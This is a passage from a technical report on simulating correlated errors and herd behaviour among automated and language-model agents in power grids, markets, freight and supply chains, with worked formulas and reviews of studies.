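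The second experiment put the models in a market for one asset over 100 rounds, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value jumped from $100 to $120 and later fell to $90. As language models replaced random traders, the price followed the true value more closely.

| Model, when it made up all the traders | Gap sensitivity λ | Average distance of price from true value |
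|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | $1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | $1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | $2.10 |

In the third experiment, every trader received the same eight comments in every round, all stating that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30% too high. Adding AI traders now made the market worse, and once they had replaced all the random traders, the price was five to seven times as far from the true value as in a market of only random traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's moved the price toward the true value, whereas all their orders did when the comments were neutral and mixed. The agents' similarity therefore helped when their shared information was right and did harm when it was wrong, so a simulation has to be able to corrupt shared inputs as well as shared models.

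The evidence is limited. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, each of which appears in six pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations. The paper's table of capability scores lists eight models, most of them small and cheap, such as Llama 3.2 3B and GPT-5 nano, and none was the strongest its maker offered. GPT-5.4 nano, also in the table, ranks third in users' ratings but second from last on the knowledge test. Weak models may answer more erratically, which would lower their measured correlation even if their underlying tendencies were the same. The markets ran with only five random seeds per condition, or three in the experiment with misleading comments. That experiment also told the traders to use the lower value, so it partly measured how readily the models follow instructions.

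### Giving each controller its tags

Ross and colleagues divide the remainder into a component common to a model family, a component common to every agent and a component of the agent's own. A modeller can extend the idea to anything controllers have in common, using the inventory described earlier:

1. Give each controller a tag for its model, its data feed, its supplier and its cloud service.
2. For each type of tag, choose the share of the error variance that it causes.
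3. For every distinct tag, such as "weather feed B", draw one random number that all its holders use.
4. Draw one more random number for each controller and add the parts together.

With three types of tag, a controller's error is

error = σ × [√a × M + √b × F + √c × S + √(1 − a − b − c) × I]

where M, F and S are the draws for its model, feed and supplier, I is its own draw, and a, b and c are the shares. Each draw comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between two controllers is the sum of the shares of the tags they have in common. With a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, two controllers with the same model and feed have a correlation of 0.4, and two with only the same feed have 0.1.

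Nuclear engineers use a similar scheme for digital control systems. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) treats a common failure as a cause plus a coupling factor, the condition that lets one cause reach several components. It gives each group of coupled components its own share of the failures.

The modeller must also decide how long each draw lasts. A biased model is biased all day, while a faulty reading may last only until the next one arrives. Suppose a forecast is wrong by 1 MW in every hour of a day. If the simulation keeps the same draw, the error adds up to 24 MWh, but if it makes a new draw every hour, the errors partly cancel and the typical total is only 4.9 MWh. Redrawing a persistent error every hour therefore understates its total, just as treating different controllers' shared errors as independent does.

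On-or-off faults need a separate step. At the start of each simulated day, the program randomly draws whether each supplier, feed and cloud service fails. If one fails, every controller tagged with it switches to its fallback. Controllers that share a supplier may have different fallbacks, so the simulation should look up each controller's fallback separately.

Correlations from other papers need checking before use. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, estimate ρ at about 0.60 from the holdings of US investment managers. In their equation, ρ multiplies a noise term common to all AI traders, and √(1 − ρ²) multiplies each trader's own noise. If both kinds of noise are equally variable, the correlation between two traders' errors is ρ², or 0.36. In the formula for 1,000 controllers, a correlation of 0.36 gives a total error of about 600 MW, while 0.60 gives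 about 775 MW.

### Estimating how much is shared

The most direct way to measure how strongly controllers' errors are correlated is to give every controller the same inputs and record the errors. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, suggest doing this for AI agents within one organisation, and including cases that none of them met in training. Correlations from routine cases may not hold in an emergency. With 64 scenarios, a measured correlation of 0.1 has a standard error of about 0.12, so it is indistinguishable from zero. Reducing the standard error to 0.03 takes roughly 1,100 scenarios.

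Spiro's measurement shows how a modeller can count the same event twice. If a storm that no forecast could have predicted makes every controller underestimate demand, their errors correlate strongly. But the simulation may already draw the storm at random, in which case the modeller should not also add it to the controllers' common error. The modeller should measure errors against the best forecast available at the time, which leaves only the mistakes the controllers could have avoided.

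Data about on-or-off faults usually come from an incident log. Reliability engineers summarise it with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause affecting the whole group. According to *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026), the beta factor is usually about 1 to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher when components share an environment, design or maintenance. Identical software with identical inputs probably belongs at the higher end.

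The beta-factor model assumes that a common fault disables the whole group, but real faults often disable only part of it. The alpha-factor model, which *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) describes, records the fraction of failure events that involve exactly one, two, three or more components. Suppose four controllers have 200 failure events in their log, of which 190 involved one controller, 6 involved two, 2 involved three and 2 involved all four. That makes 216 individual failures. At least one other controller failed in the same event in 26 of these (12%), and all four failed together in 8 (3.7%). If each controller fails on 1% of days, the 3.7% gives a total failure about once in 2,700 days, while using 12% as the beta factor gives one about every 830 days.

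Joint failures may be possible even if the log contains none. After 1,000 days without one, the true rate could be as high as three in 1,000 days, at 95% confidence. When the log is this short, the study should run with several values, such as 1%, 10% and 50%.

### One fault in several sectors

Nothing limits a common tag to one kind of infrastructure. Suppose four controllers run a substation, a water network, a city's traffic signals and a warehouse, and each fails on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail on the same day is

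0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 100 million

which is about once in 274,000 years. If a tenth of each controller's failures come from a supplier that all four use, and a fault there stops them all, the chance is

0.1 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000

or about once in three years. Almost all of the second figure comes from the assumed tenth. With a share of one in a hundred, the chance would be 1 in 10,000, still 10,000 times the independent figure.

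Faults in shared software have disabled many systems at once. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on Windows computers, and about 8.5 million of them crashed. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed procedures, and banks and broadcasters lost systems on the same day. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many of the computers by hand.

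A modeller who tagged those organisations only by AI model, data feed and cloud service would have found little in common between an airline and a hospital. Both relied on the same security software running underneath everything else, so the supplier tag should also cover operating systems and security tools.

Faults shared by many machines also slow recovery. If a technician needs 15 minutes per machine, ten technicians need 25 hours to repair 1,000 crashed machines. A simulation that gives every failure the same repair time leaves out the time machines spend waiting for a technician.

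The effects can also combine across sectors. The water in the invented town's tank lasts six hours, enough for the four-hour substation outage described earlier. Suppose a faulty update causes that outage and also stops the software that sends out repair crews, extending the outage to seven hours. The town then has no water for an hour, although neither failure alone would have emptied the tank.

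In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the Federal Reserve treat an accidental bad update as a shock that hits every agent at once, at a time set outside their mathematical model. They show mathematically that the risk from a common AI model remains however many agents there are, though they describe the numbers in their analysis as illustrative. They conclude that monitoring cannot remove this risk and that only limiting agents' dependence on the common AI model beforehand can.

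A simulation can test measures such as a staged release. If the supplier sends each update to 5% of its customers and waits a day before updating the rest, a simulated fault that appears within that day should stop only those 5%. A fault that appears only in a heat wave would pass through every stage.

### Whether mixing suppliers helps

Mixing models from different suppliers reduces the total error only to the extent that the models fail for different reasons. For example, if 1,000 controllers each have a typical error of 1 MW, with the model accounting for 0.3 of the variance and a common weather feed for 0.1, the typical total error is 633 MW when they all use one model. Splitting them 400, 300 and 300 among three independent models reduces it to 450 MW, and giving every controller its own model would reduce it to 318 MW. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the weather feed, which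 mixing models does not affect.

Models from different companies may not be independent. In Kim and colleagues' data, sharing a company raised two models' agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points, so switching to another company's model removes little of that agreement. Two models sold by different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. Reid and colleagues recommend checking whether agents share a base model, fine-tuning data and prompts, and a buyer can ask a supplier about these. Many of the Virginia data centres disconnected from the grid during the same voltage dip, although they had different owners and varied equipment.

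Training several models on the same data may not stop them from failing on the same cases. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, distinguish two reasons for such shared failures. If the failure depends on the random numbers used in training, retraining with new ones gives models that fail on different cases. If the case is missing from the data, every model trained on that data can fail, and only more data helps. Suppose one outage in 500 lasts longer than the town's tank. A record of 500 outages has a 37% chance of containing no such outage, and a record of 1,500 has a 5% chance. If forty towns each train their own valve software on the same incomplete record, the software in all of them could fail during a long outage.

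A second supplier may also be less accurate than the first. Suppose the best product has errors of 1 MW, with a correlation of 0.5 between its copies, so that 1,000 copies have a total error of 707 MW. The alternative has errors of 1.2 MW and the same correlation between its own copies. If half of the controllers use each product, the total error falls to 652 MW when the correlation between the two products is 0.2, but rises to 739 MW when it is 0.4. The break-even correlation is about 0.33, so deciding whether to split the controllers requires testing both products together.

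When a fault shuts down all of a supplier's controllers, using several suppliers replaces rare large losses with more frequent smaller ones. If one supplier controls 1,000 MW and fails one day in 1,000, the grid loses all 1,000 MW on that day. With four equally reliable suppliers controlling 250 MW each, the grid loses 250 MW on about four days in 1,000, and the average loss is the same. Four suppliers are much safer for a grid that can absorb a 500 MW loss, but a grid that can absorb only 200 MW would have about four times as many days with a loss it cannot absorb.

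The same reasoning applies across sectors. If a town loses its water whenever any one of four systems fails, it is more likely to lose water with four suppliers than with one, but separate suppliers are far safer if each system can take over from the others. The modeller can tell which case applies by running the study with a common supplier and again with separate ones, keeping the individual failure rates the same. The freight study in the next section also has a result on mixed models.

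## Modelling many agents that react to the same signal

A shared signal is a price, forecast, voltage or congestion reading that many agents observe and react to. Unlike the shared errors in the previous section, it can make agents act in the same way at the same time even when none of them has made a mistake. For example, it is sensible for one car owner to charge when electricity is cheap, but if a million owners do the same, their demand raises the price. The outcome then depends on how quickly the price changes and how quickly the owners respond.

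### When swings grow

In an invented electricity market, the operator sets a new price every five minutes, based on demand in the previous five. Each megawatt of demand above normal raises the next price by b = $0.06, and each dollar above the usual price makes the agents use k = 20 MW less. If demand rises by 100 MW, the price goes up by $6 and the agents cut their demand to 120 MW below normal. The low demand then makes the next price too low, and so on:

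next deviation = −bk × present deviation

Here bk is 1.2, so each swing is 20% larger than the last. If bk were below 1, the swings would die out.

Now suppose that only a random half of the agents respond in each period, while the rest carry on as before. Half of the old deviation stays and half gives way to the new response, so the multiplier becomes

1 − (1 + bk) ÷ 2 = −0.1

and the disturbance almost vanishes in one period. If a fraction f of the agents responds each time, the multiplier is 1 − f(1 + bk), and swings die out as long as f is below 2 ÷ (1 + bk). At bk = 1.2 that allows up to 91% of the agents to respond at once, and at bk = 5 only a third.

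Staggering helps less if agents act on an old price. Suppose every agent responds in every period, but half use the latest price and half use the one before. The next deviation is then −bk times the average of the last two deviations. The table shows all three cases for bk = 1.2, as deviations from normal demand in megawatts.

| Period | All respond to the latest price | Half respond, half carry on | All respond, half to the older price |
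|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −120 | −10 | −60 |
| 2 | 144 | 1 | −24 |
| 3 | −173 | 0 | 50 |
| 4 | 207 | 0 | −16 |
| 5 | −249 | 0 | −21 |

In the last column the swings shrink slowly, but they would grow if bk exceeded 2. When half the agents wait and then read the latest price, the threshold rises to 3. A modeller therefore needs to know whether a device checks the price again after a delay.

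The number k describes the combined response of the whole population. It could represent 20,000 homes that each shift 1 kW per dollar. A pilot project with a tenth of those homes would have a bk of 0.12 and show no swings. Real swings also don't grow forever, because batteries fill up and generators reach their limits. In a simulation that includes those limits, an unstable market eventually jumps back and forth between them.

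### Passing wholesale prices to consumers

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011) proved a more general version of this condition in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*. In their model, the grid operator does not know how consumers will react to a price, so it assumes that demand in the next five minutes will equal demand in the last five. It sets the price at the cost of producing one more unit, and consumers then adjust their demand.

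Roozbehani and colleagues proved that the market settles if consumers are always less sensitive to the price than producers are. In the invented market, producers' output changes by 1 ÷ b for each dollar, so the ratio of consumers' sensitivity to producers' is k ÷ (1 ÷ b) = bk. Real supply and demand curves bend, so they take the largest ratio at any price, and they usually measure sensitivity in percentages. A market can fail this test and still be stable. In one of their examples, the percentage ratio was 2, but the market was stable because part of the demand did not respond to the price.

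A market that passes this test can still be very volatile. With small random disturbances, the upper limit on the average size of the swings is proportional to 1 ÷ (1 − ratio), so it is five times as high at a ratio of 0.9 as at 0.5. Roozbehani and colleagues also simulated single days with five-minute prices and demand averaging about 4,000 MW. In a market where nearly all demand responded to the price, volatility was 51 times as high as with no response. In another, where much more of the demand ignored the price, it was 2.3 times as high. The two markets also had different cost curves, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of price response, but in further repeated simulations, volatility rose steadily as the unresponsive share of demand fell.

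An operator could try to calm the market by forecasting demand from a longer record. In the simulations, this worked for small disturbances at ratios up to about 3, but at ratios above 1.05 it did not bring the market back from every starting point. A modeller who tests a remedy only with small disturbances could miss this failure.

The model has no limits on power lines or generators, and consumers can instantly change their demand by any amount. Roozbehani and colleagues expect that limiting how fast consumers can react would make the market more stable.

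### Cars that charge when power is cheap

Most simulations of price-responsive car charging leave out the effect of charging on prices. Hirth (2026), in *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, reviewed 38 simulation studies of how such charging affects local grids and found that 34 used prices fixed in advance. Almost all of the 38 showed a new peak as the cars charged together in the cheapest hours.

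How much this matters depends on how the price forms. In a day-ahead market, retailers can submit bids that already allow for their customers' response, so price and demand settle together. Suppose a low price would attract 100 MW of extra charging if it stayed low. With the same b and k as before, the extra demand D satisfies D = 100 − k × (b × D), which gives

D = 100 ÷ (1 + bk) = 45 MW

A simulation with a fixed price shows all 100 MW, while one in which the price follows demand with a delay shows growing swings around 45 MW. The three results come from the same agents and costs.

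Hirth simulated 100 German households that share one transformer, for every hour of a year. Fifty of them had a car that charged at 11 kW, could feed power back to the grid and minimised its owner's bill. To link the cars to the national price, Hirth assumed 190,000 identical neighbourhoods and fitted a price formula to German data for 2025:

price in euros per MWh = 0.0018 × R³ + a correction for each hour

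R is national demand in gigawatts, including the charging, minus wind and solar output. Adding 10 GW of charging raises the first term from €49 to €115 if R starts at 30, but only from about €0.20 to €6 if R starts at 5. The price therefore restrains charging less when wind and sun are plentiful.

The table shows how much the cars raised the neighbourhood's peak demand. Hirth measured the peak as average demand in the highest 1% of hours, adjusted for the extra electricity the cars use.

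| Case | Fixed prices | Prices that respond |
|---|---|---|
| Base case | +260% | +5% |
| Chargers twice as powerful | +549% | +8% |
| National fleet half as large, same local share | +260% | +42% |
| National fleet a quarter as large, same local share | +260% | +78% |
| Scenario for 2035 with much more wind and solar | +264% | +43% |

The middle rows matter for a neighbourhood that adopts electric cars early. The national price responds to the national fleet, so it does little to spread out charging on one street where everyone has an electric car. Without the adjustment for extra consumption, the base-case peak rises by about a quarter.

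Hirth's result assumes that retailers correctly anticipate how the cars will charge, though Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that they currently do not. It also assumes that prices are available to the cars a month ahead. The 5% therefore applies once the market has adapted, and a study of a sudden rise in car numbers needs a case in which prices lag. The feedback also does not always remove the peak. Hirth describes a European market model with 15 million German cars, in which the national charging peak was 75% higher with fixed prices than with prices that responded to charging. Even with responding prices, charging still reached 40 GW in single hours.

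Some signals are fixed, and the simulation should keep them fixed. *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in Alberta in which one group of owners received 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home during set hours, mainly at night. The reward stayed the same however many cars were charging. The researchers assigned the cars in each group to imaginary transformers, each serving ten homes, and compared the total load with capacities of 12 to 24 kW.

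The reward moved charging out of the evening as intended, but so many cars charged together at night that overloads more than doubled. In a second group, software staggered charging among cars that shared a transformer, which reduced evening overloads without adding any at night. Owners in that group overrode the software less than 1% of the time. But 20 of its 70 cars left the experiment, compared with 9 of 70 in the reward group, and Bailey and colleagues attribute part of the difference to software problems.

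A price can also depend on the load on the local grid. In a field experiment in Utrecht, included in Hirth's review, the network charge varied with how heavily the local transformer was loaded. Congestion fell by 21%, from 1.6% to 1.3% of the time.

### Random delays

In Britain, *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require new home and workplace chargers to stagger their responses by waiting, by default, for a random time of up to 600 seconds. Chargers must also support delays of up to 1,800 seconds and allow the maximum to be changed remotely. According to BSI's *Smart EV charging regulations requirements*, the purpose is to protect the grid when many chargers operate at the same time.

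Delaying chargers' starts by up to ten minutes slows the rise in demand but barely changes the peak. If a million 7 kW chargers responded to the same cheap hour without delays, demand would jump by 7,000 MW. With the delays, it rises by 700 MW a minute, which gives generators time to follow. But if each car needs 45 minutes of charging, all of them are still charging together after ten minutes. The peak falls only when the window for starting, W, is longer than the charging time, S. The largest share of cars charging at once is then S ÷ W. Spreading the starts over three hours would cut the peak to a quarter, or 1,750 MW.

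Hirth's review lists a simulation of ten American local grids. The residential peak rose by 20% when cars started charging as soon as the cheap period began, and fell by 5% when they started at random times. The random start times were probably spread over hours, since a spread of a few minutes could not have had that effect.

Leaving out the delays before agents respond would exaggerate the sudden jump in demand in a model of a national grid's frequency, but delays of ten minutes make almost no difference in an hourly model of a neighbourhood transformer.

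### Batteries that chase the balancing price

Grid operators correct small differences between supply and demand by paying for reserves. The Belgian operator also publishes a price for these imbalances every minute and encourages companies to help by departing from their schedules. In *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues (2026) used Belgian data for 2023 to simulate what happens as more batteries respond. Each battery discharged at full power above one price, charged at full power below a lower one, and otherwise did nothing. These threshold prices varied with how much risk the owners were willing to take.

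The first 200 MW of batteries reduced the operator's balancing costs by about 12.5%. Beyond that, the batteries increasingly overshot, and from 450 MW the costs were higher than with no extra batteries. The owners were still making money at that point, so they had no financial reason to stop.

Suppose the grid is 100 MW short and 300 MW of batteries share one price threshold. They all discharge and overshoot, creating a 200 MW surplus. The price falls, so they all charge, which leaves the grid 400 MW short. If they keep switching, the average imbalance is still a 100 MW shortage, the same as before they acted. Bruninx and colleagues found the same pattern. The minute-by-minute imbalances grew, while the 15-minute averages that determine what companies pay hardly changed. A simulation with 15-minute steps would miss these swings.

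The price formula also changes the result. The current formula keeps the price flat while the imbalance is under 25 MW, but the price can jump above that. Using a volume-weighted average of the different reserves' prices instead gave the lowest costs once there were 300 MW or more of extra batteries, probably because the less extreme prices triggered fewer batteries at once.

Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb (2026), in *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information*, argue that publishing the price more often gives companies more chances to help balance the grid. They add that companies need automation to use these chances, and that more frequent publication can contribute to overshoots. Lips and Lens (2025) modelled two companies that each decide whether to take part in balancing, and warn that such responses can cause large oscillations in the reserves.

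A forecast changes what it predicts once traders act on it. *Predicting and Publishing Accurate Imbalance Prices Using MCTS* (2024) accounts for this by searching for a price that will still be right after batteries have reacted to it. In the paper's simulations, where RL agents ran the batteries, the published prices were 20.4% more accurate than those from Belgium's current method under ideal conditions and 12.8% more accurate under more realistic ones.

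### Navigation apps

On roads, the shared signal is travel time. Suppose a motorway and a road through a town lead to the same bridge. Moving 100 cars from the motorway to the town road in a five-minute period shortens the motorway trip by one minute and lengthens the town trip by three. The difference between the two trips therefore changes by four minutes, or 0.04 minutes per car (b). If 30 drivers switch roads for every minute of difference (k), bk is 0.04 × 30 = 1.2, and the queue moves back and forth between the roads in growing swings. Doubling the share of drivers who follow a routing app doubles k.

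Traffic has a longer delay than the electricity market, because a driver who chose the town road ten minutes ago is still on it when the app reports that it is full. A navigation company can reduce the swings by dividing its users between the routes, since it knows how many it has sent down each one, but it can only estimate what its competitors' users will do. The modeller therefore has to find out whether each app accounts for the effect of its own recommendations, and what share of drivers uses it.

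Thai, Laurent-Brouty and Bayen modelled the Los Angeles road network in 2016 with two kinds of driver: those who used a routing app and those who knew little about the smaller roads. As app use grew, average travel times fell, but more traffic left the motorways for local streets in the neighbouring cities. A simulation that includes only the main roads would show the shorter travel times but not the extra traffic on local streets.

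In January 2018 Leonia, a New Jersey borough near the George Washington Bridge, closed about 60 streets to outside drivers at rush hour because navigation apps were directing commuters through them. A simulation of such a town needs a closed loop between the apps and the local authority, since the authority's response also changes the routes that the apps recommend.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

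On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

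High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Suppose that each contract it sells leads to m contracts of trading in the next minute. Then

next minute's volume = normal volume + 0.09 × m × this minute's volume

With m = 5 the multiplier is 0.45, and volume settles at 1 ÷ (1 − 0.45) = 1.8 times normal, so the program sells 80% faster than planned. If m is above 11, volume grows every minute, and it does not oscillate because the multiplier is positive. A simulation that fed the program recorded volume from a normal day would instead show it selling at a steady pace.

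In the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28 pm, the futures price fell by more than 5%. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover when trading resumed. A model needs to include the safeguard and use a time step short enough to represent the pause, or the simulated fall will continue for too long.

In 2012, Paddrik and colleagues reproduced the crash with a simulated futures market. Several classes of trader, distinguished by how fast they traded and where they placed their orders, submitted random orders at rates that matched real trading. The experiments supported the regulators' explanation by showing that the selling program could have caused such a crash, but they did not rule out other causes. The exchange's owner disputed how much the program mattered, and a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive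 orders in the same market, including on the day of the crash.

### Fifty AI shippers and twenty carriers

Unlike traders and batteries, language models react to text as well as numbers. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tests whether they also crowd together. It simulates a freight market in which 50 shippers, each run by a commercial language model, hire 20 trucking companies over 30 days.

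Each day every shipper had one load to send. The prompt listed the available carriers with their prices, customer ratings, daily capacity and specialties, and stated the shipper's priority, such as low cost or reliability. The model ranked three carriers. The load went to the first of them with room, and if all three were full it went unserved and the shipper paid a penalty. Total capacity was 1.3 times expected demand. Each carrier changed its price daily by the rule

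next price = price × [1 + 0.1 × (tons requested ÷ capacity − 1)]

within a floor and a cap. A carrier with room for 50 tons that received requests for 250 would therefore raise its price by 40% for the next day.

On the first day, the models crowded onto one carrier. In one set of 20 carriers, OpenAI's model sent 34 to 38 of its 50 requests to the same carrier, whichever kind of rating the prompt showed. Models from Anthropic and Google also chose that carrier most often. It combined a low price with high reliability, so no agent had made a mistake by choosing it. With other sets of carriers, the favourite was different and received 14 to 37 requests.

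Demand then spread across more carriers. Ezaki and colleagues measured concentration as the three most popular carriers' share of first choices, giving recent days more weight. This share fell from 79% on the first day to 42% by the end of the month, compared with 18% for random choices. In one run, the most popular carrier on the first day went from 74% of requests to about 12%, while its price rose to the cap within 13 days. Carriers with few or no ratings took the excess requests and earned ratings of their own.

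To find out what spread the demand, the researchers made prices respond two to five times more slowly. The favourite's share fell more gradually but ended at about the same level, 15 to 17%. Capacity limits therefore moved the demand elsewhere, and prices determined how quickly. The adjustment raised the average price from 0.53 to 0.96 in the study's units and halved shippers' net benefit.

The researchers also replayed the first day's choices without any market response. The top three carriers then held 80% of requests, almost twice the 43% in the full simulation. Someone who tested the models on only one day's choices would have wrongly predicted a lasting near-monopoly.

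A fixed formula did not reproduce the language models' behaviour. When all the shippers ranked carriers by the same weighted score, only 23% of loads got a truck, compared with about 90% when language models made the choices. The identical scores sent every shipper to the same three carriers, while the models' choices varied enough to fill the others.

The prompt normally gave each carrier's total daily capacity but not how much was left. When the researchers added the remaining tons, final concentration fell from 46% to 29% and the shippers' net benefit doubled. First-day requests were spread as widely as if nine carriers had shared them equally, compared with about three without the extra information, so the market had no initial crowding to correct.

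This remedy depends on fresh information. The shippers chose one after another, and each saw the capacity left by those before it. If thousands of agents read the same capacity figure at the same moment, they could all rush to the carrier with the most room, as the batteries did with the balancing price. A modeller testing the remedy for a real platform should include the platform's delay in updating the figure.

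Dividing the shippers almost equally among the three companies' models led to a final concentration of 41%, compared with 46% for OpenAI's model alone. The mixed market was run only five times, so the difference could be chance. The models favoured the same carrier, so mixing them could not do much on the first day. Shuffling the list of carriers or showing their popularity also had no clear effect.

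The choice of model did matter when all the shippers used the same one. With Anthropic's model, concentration stayed between 25% and 31% however many carriers the prompt listed. With the other two, it rose sharply once the list grew beyond about ten carriers, reaching 43% for OpenAI's model and 51% for Google's when all 20 were listed. Part of that rise is mechanical, because shippers who see longer lists are more likely to see the same favourite carrier.

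Several features of the study limit how far its results generalize. All 50 shippers used nearly the same prompt, so Ezaki and colleagues treat the crowding on the first day as a worst case. The models were small, such as GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Carriers followed a fixed pricing rule and could not try to attract the AI shippers, and a carrier's reliability had no effect on whether the goods arrived.

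### Building the response into a simulation

Modellers should let the signal respond to the agents wherever the real one does. A simulation with a fixed signal can exaggerate simultaneous responses that prices would have spread out, as in Hirth's neighbourhood, or miss swings that only the feedback creates, as with the Belgian batteries. It also cannot show the recovery or its cost.

Before running a full study, a modeller can estimate how close the system is to instability:

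1. Freeze the agents, add a known amount of demand and record how far the signal moves. Dividing the movement by the added demand gives b.
2. Shift the signal by a known amount, hold it there and record the change in the agents' total demand. Dividing that by the shift gives k.
3. Multiply the two and compare the result with 2 ÷ f − 1, where f is the fraction of agents that respond in each period. The limit is 1 if all of them respond and 3 if half do.

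The second step needs several shifts of different sizes, because k can change abruptly. The 10,000 home batteries in an earlier section all began charging when the price was $20 below its usual level. Between $10 and $15 below, k is zero. Between $19.50 and $20.50 below, all 50 MW switches on, so k is 50 MW per dollar. With b = $0.06, bk is 3, and the batteries switch on and off together whenever the price is near the $20 threshold.

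The estimate is only a guide when the signal has long delays or the agents remember past prices, so the full simulation still has to include delays and memory. It should also run with different numbers of agents, because the Belgian costs and the German peaks changed direction as the fleets grew. In Hirth's simulation with responding prices, the neighbourhood's peak stayed below its original level until about 35% of households had a price-optimised car, so a study that stopped at 20% would have shown only benefits.

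## Simulating automated stock replenishment in supply chains

Orders in a supply chain can swing widely even when companies have no shared signal to react to. Each company mostly sees the orders its own customers place, and its reaction to them becomes its supplier's demand. The bullwhip effect is the growth of order swings from each company to its supplier. It can appear even when every company follows a sensible written rule. Language-model agents add more swings because the same agent may order different amounts in the same situation.

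### Why orders vary more than sales

Companies widely use base-stock rules to decide what to order, according to *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026). In the order-up-to form, the company sets a target and orders whatever is missing:

order = target − (stock on hand + stock on order − cases owed to customers)

target = forecast of weekly demand × L + safety margin

Here L is the number of weeks of demand the target must cover. Some authors count only the delivery time and others add the week until the next order, so a modeller who copies a formula should check which definition it uses.

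Suppose a shop sells 100 cases a week, forecasts demand with the average of its last five weeks of sales (p = 5), and sets its stock target to cover two weeks of forecast demand (L = 2). One week it sells 150 cases. This raises the average by 10 and the target by 20, so the shop orders 170 cases, 150 to replace what it sold and 20 to reach the new target. Five weeks later the busy week drops out of the average, the target falls by 20, and the shop orders 80. A single 50-case rise in sales has pushed orders 70 cases above normal and later 20 below.

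The swing grows only when there is both a forecast and a delay. Averaging carries part of a one-off rise into the forecast as if it would last, and the shop then multiplies that error by the number of weeks it has to cover. With a fixed target, the shop would have ordered 150 and passed the swing on unchanged.

Variance depends on squared deviations, and 70² + 20² is 2.12 times 50². Chen, Drezner and colleagues proved in 2000 that, when demand is independent from week to week, this ratio is a minimum for any L and p:

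variance of orders ÷ variance of demand ≥ 1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

The actual ratio is higher if the safety margin also rises after a busy week. Over four stages, the minimum ratio is 2.12⁴, or about 20. It drops to 9.3 if every stage forecasts from customer sales instead of the orders it receives. The table follows the busy week up a chain of four identical stages, leaving out the time that orders take to travel.

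| Stage | Order after the busy week | Order five weeks later | Order variance ÷ customers' variance | The same ratio if all stages see customer sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 170 | 80 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Wholesaler | 198 | 44 | 5.1 | 3.9 |
| Distributor | 237 | −18 | 13.5 | 6.3 |
| Factory | 292 | −120 | 37.7 | 9.3 |

The factory's ratio of 37.7 is well above the minimum of 20 because the effects coincide. The retailer's low order reaches the wholesaler in the same week that the retailer's high order drops out of the wholesaler's average, and both push the wholesaler's next order down. The negative orders are returns. If the chain doesn't allow returns, the code has to set negative orders to zero, which reduces the swings but leaves the surplus in the warehouse.

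A modeller can check new code against the formula, which the open-source simulator in *Deepbullwhip* (2026) matches to within 0.14% for a single stage. In its four-stage semiconductor chain, order swings exceeded the single-stage minimum by a factor of 1.6 at the second stage and 27.7 at the fourth. Those figures come from one simulated demand path with a sudden jump, so another path could give quite different ones.

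### The beer game

Jay Forrester developed the beer game at MIT, and teachers have used it to demonstrate the bullwhip effect since the 1950s, according to *Behaviorally Grounded Model-Based and Model Free Cost Reduction* (2022). Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory, and each decides weekly how many cases to order. In a common version, an order takes one week to reach the supplier and the delivery takes two more. The players cannot talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what customers buy. Each case in stock costs $0.50 a week, and each case owed costs $1. Customers buy four cases a week for four weeks and eight a week after that.

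*Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of student teams at Georgia Tech. Eleven teams that played for 20 weeks finished with costs between $696 and $8,785. Their average cost was $3,207, but the median was $1,735 because a few games with very high costs raised the average. The researchers excluded a twelfth team, at $208,920, as an anomaly.

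Croson and Donohue found in 2006 that the bullwhip effect persists in the beer game even without its usual operational causes, and attributed part of it to players who neglect stock in transit. Suppose a shop is 12 cases short and deliveries take three weeks. A player who counts everything in transit orders 12 extra cases once. One who counts only half orders 12, then 6, then 3, or 21 in all before the first extra delivery arrives. One who ignores stock in transit orders 12 three times and ends up with 24 too many.

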